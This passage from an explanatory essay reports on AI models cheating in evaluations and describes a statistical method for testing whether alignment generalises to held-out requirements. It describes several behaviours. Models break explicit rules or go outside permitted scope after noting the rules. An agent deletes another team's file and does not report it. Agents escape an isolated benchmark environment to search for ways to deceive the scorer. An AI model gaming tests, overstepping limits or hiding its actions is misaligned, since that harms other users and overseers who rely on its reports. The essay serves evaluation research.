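The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

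The published rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A rate of 8% could come from a model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the others, or from one that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first pattern suggests a couple of specific habits, while the second could come from a more general tendency.

Individual cases can be ambiguous too. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. It might have overlooked the other team, learned to delete the largest file first, or decided that only the free space would count.

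The models' reasoning provides some further evidence. In cybersecurity tests, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating, which it defines as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Overlooking the rules therefore does not explain the cheating by either model, but their reasoning does not show whether they were trying to solve the task, please the grader or earn reward. AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

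Cheating rates also change with instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. This shift could mean that the models were determined to pass, or that they had several cheating habits and the prompt suppressed only some of them.

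A low rate of cheating is just as hard to interpret. A model may rarely cheat because it learned the intended goal, because training removed the particular cheats being tested, or because it learned to avoid cheating when it is likely to be caught. To tell these apart, a developer would need to vary the chance of detection and test for kinds of cheating that training did not cover.

An incident that Faisal describes is stronger evidence of attention to the scorer. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. A habit of giving a particular kind of answer cannot explain an organised search for weaknesses. The agents must have represented the scorer in some way, although they may have tried to deceive it only as a means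 of completing the benchmark.

### Treating alignment as generalisation

In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed testing whether a model's good behaviour extends to requirements it was not trained on, rather than trying to identify its goal directly. They define each requirement by a way to measure failure, a set of situations to measure it in, and the highest acceptable average failure. For example, one requirement for a self-driving car might be to imitate human drivers reasonably well on ordinary roads, and another might be to avoid collisions in rare hazards.

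The developer draws requirements from a large population of them, trains on some and holds others back. The aim is to minimise the probability that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement:

P(average failure on the requirement > its threshold)

Once the car imitates people well enough, imitating them better doesn't raise its score, so better imitation cannot make up for hitting obstacles. With a single average score, better driving on ordinary roads could hide increasingly dangerous driving around hazards, because hazards are rare.

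The gap between a model's performance on the training requirements and on the full population of requirements measures how much it has learned only what it was trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define this gap using the square of the amount by which the model exceeds each threshold. If a model meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on a third of new ones, the gap is 0.3² / 3 = 0.03. Their simplest method is guaranteed to estimate the gap to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, even in the worst case, if it uses about 350,000 new requirements. A more efficient method needs fewer examples in total, but they prove that the number of requirements must still grow with the inverse square of the error.

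A pass-or-fail test is much cheaper. The developer tests the model on n new requirements, with k examples of each, and accepts it only if it meets every threshold in the sample. The numbers needed are

n = 2 log(1/δ) / ε and k = log 2 / (2γ²)

rounded up. Here ε is the share of badly violated requirements that the developer will tolerate, γ is how far above its threshold a failure rate must be to count as a bad violation, and δ is the chance of wrongly accepting a model. If all the thresholds are 20%, γ is 10 points, and ε and δ are both 5%, the test needs 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 graded answers. A model that fails more than 30% of the time on over 5% of requirements would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

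The test is strict. A model with a true failure rate of 10% on every requirement, half of what the thresholds allow, would pass all 120 only about 9% of the time, because it would probably miss at least one threshold by chance. The guarantee applies only to a model chosen before the test, so each revised model needs new requirements.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that the latest model violated. The final system picks one of these models at random for each task. They prove that this system meets every training requirement on average, provided that some single model could meet them all by a margin and that each round of training comes close enough to the best result. The proof does not cover new requirements. How many training requirements a model needs before it generalises to others is an open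 question.

The approach can expose a model that has learned only habits, since a habit that satisfies the training requirements will probably violate some of the new ones. It is less able to expose a model that aims to satisfy the scorer, because such a model could work out what each new grader rewards and pass for that reason. The population therefore needs to include cases where the usual grader is known to be wrong and the correct verdict comes from another source.

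Every guarantee also depends on how well the population of requirements represents the intended goal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent to write the requirements, but warn that the agent may share blind spots with the model being trained. Many near-duplicate requirements would make the test look thorough while leaving important parts of the goal untested.
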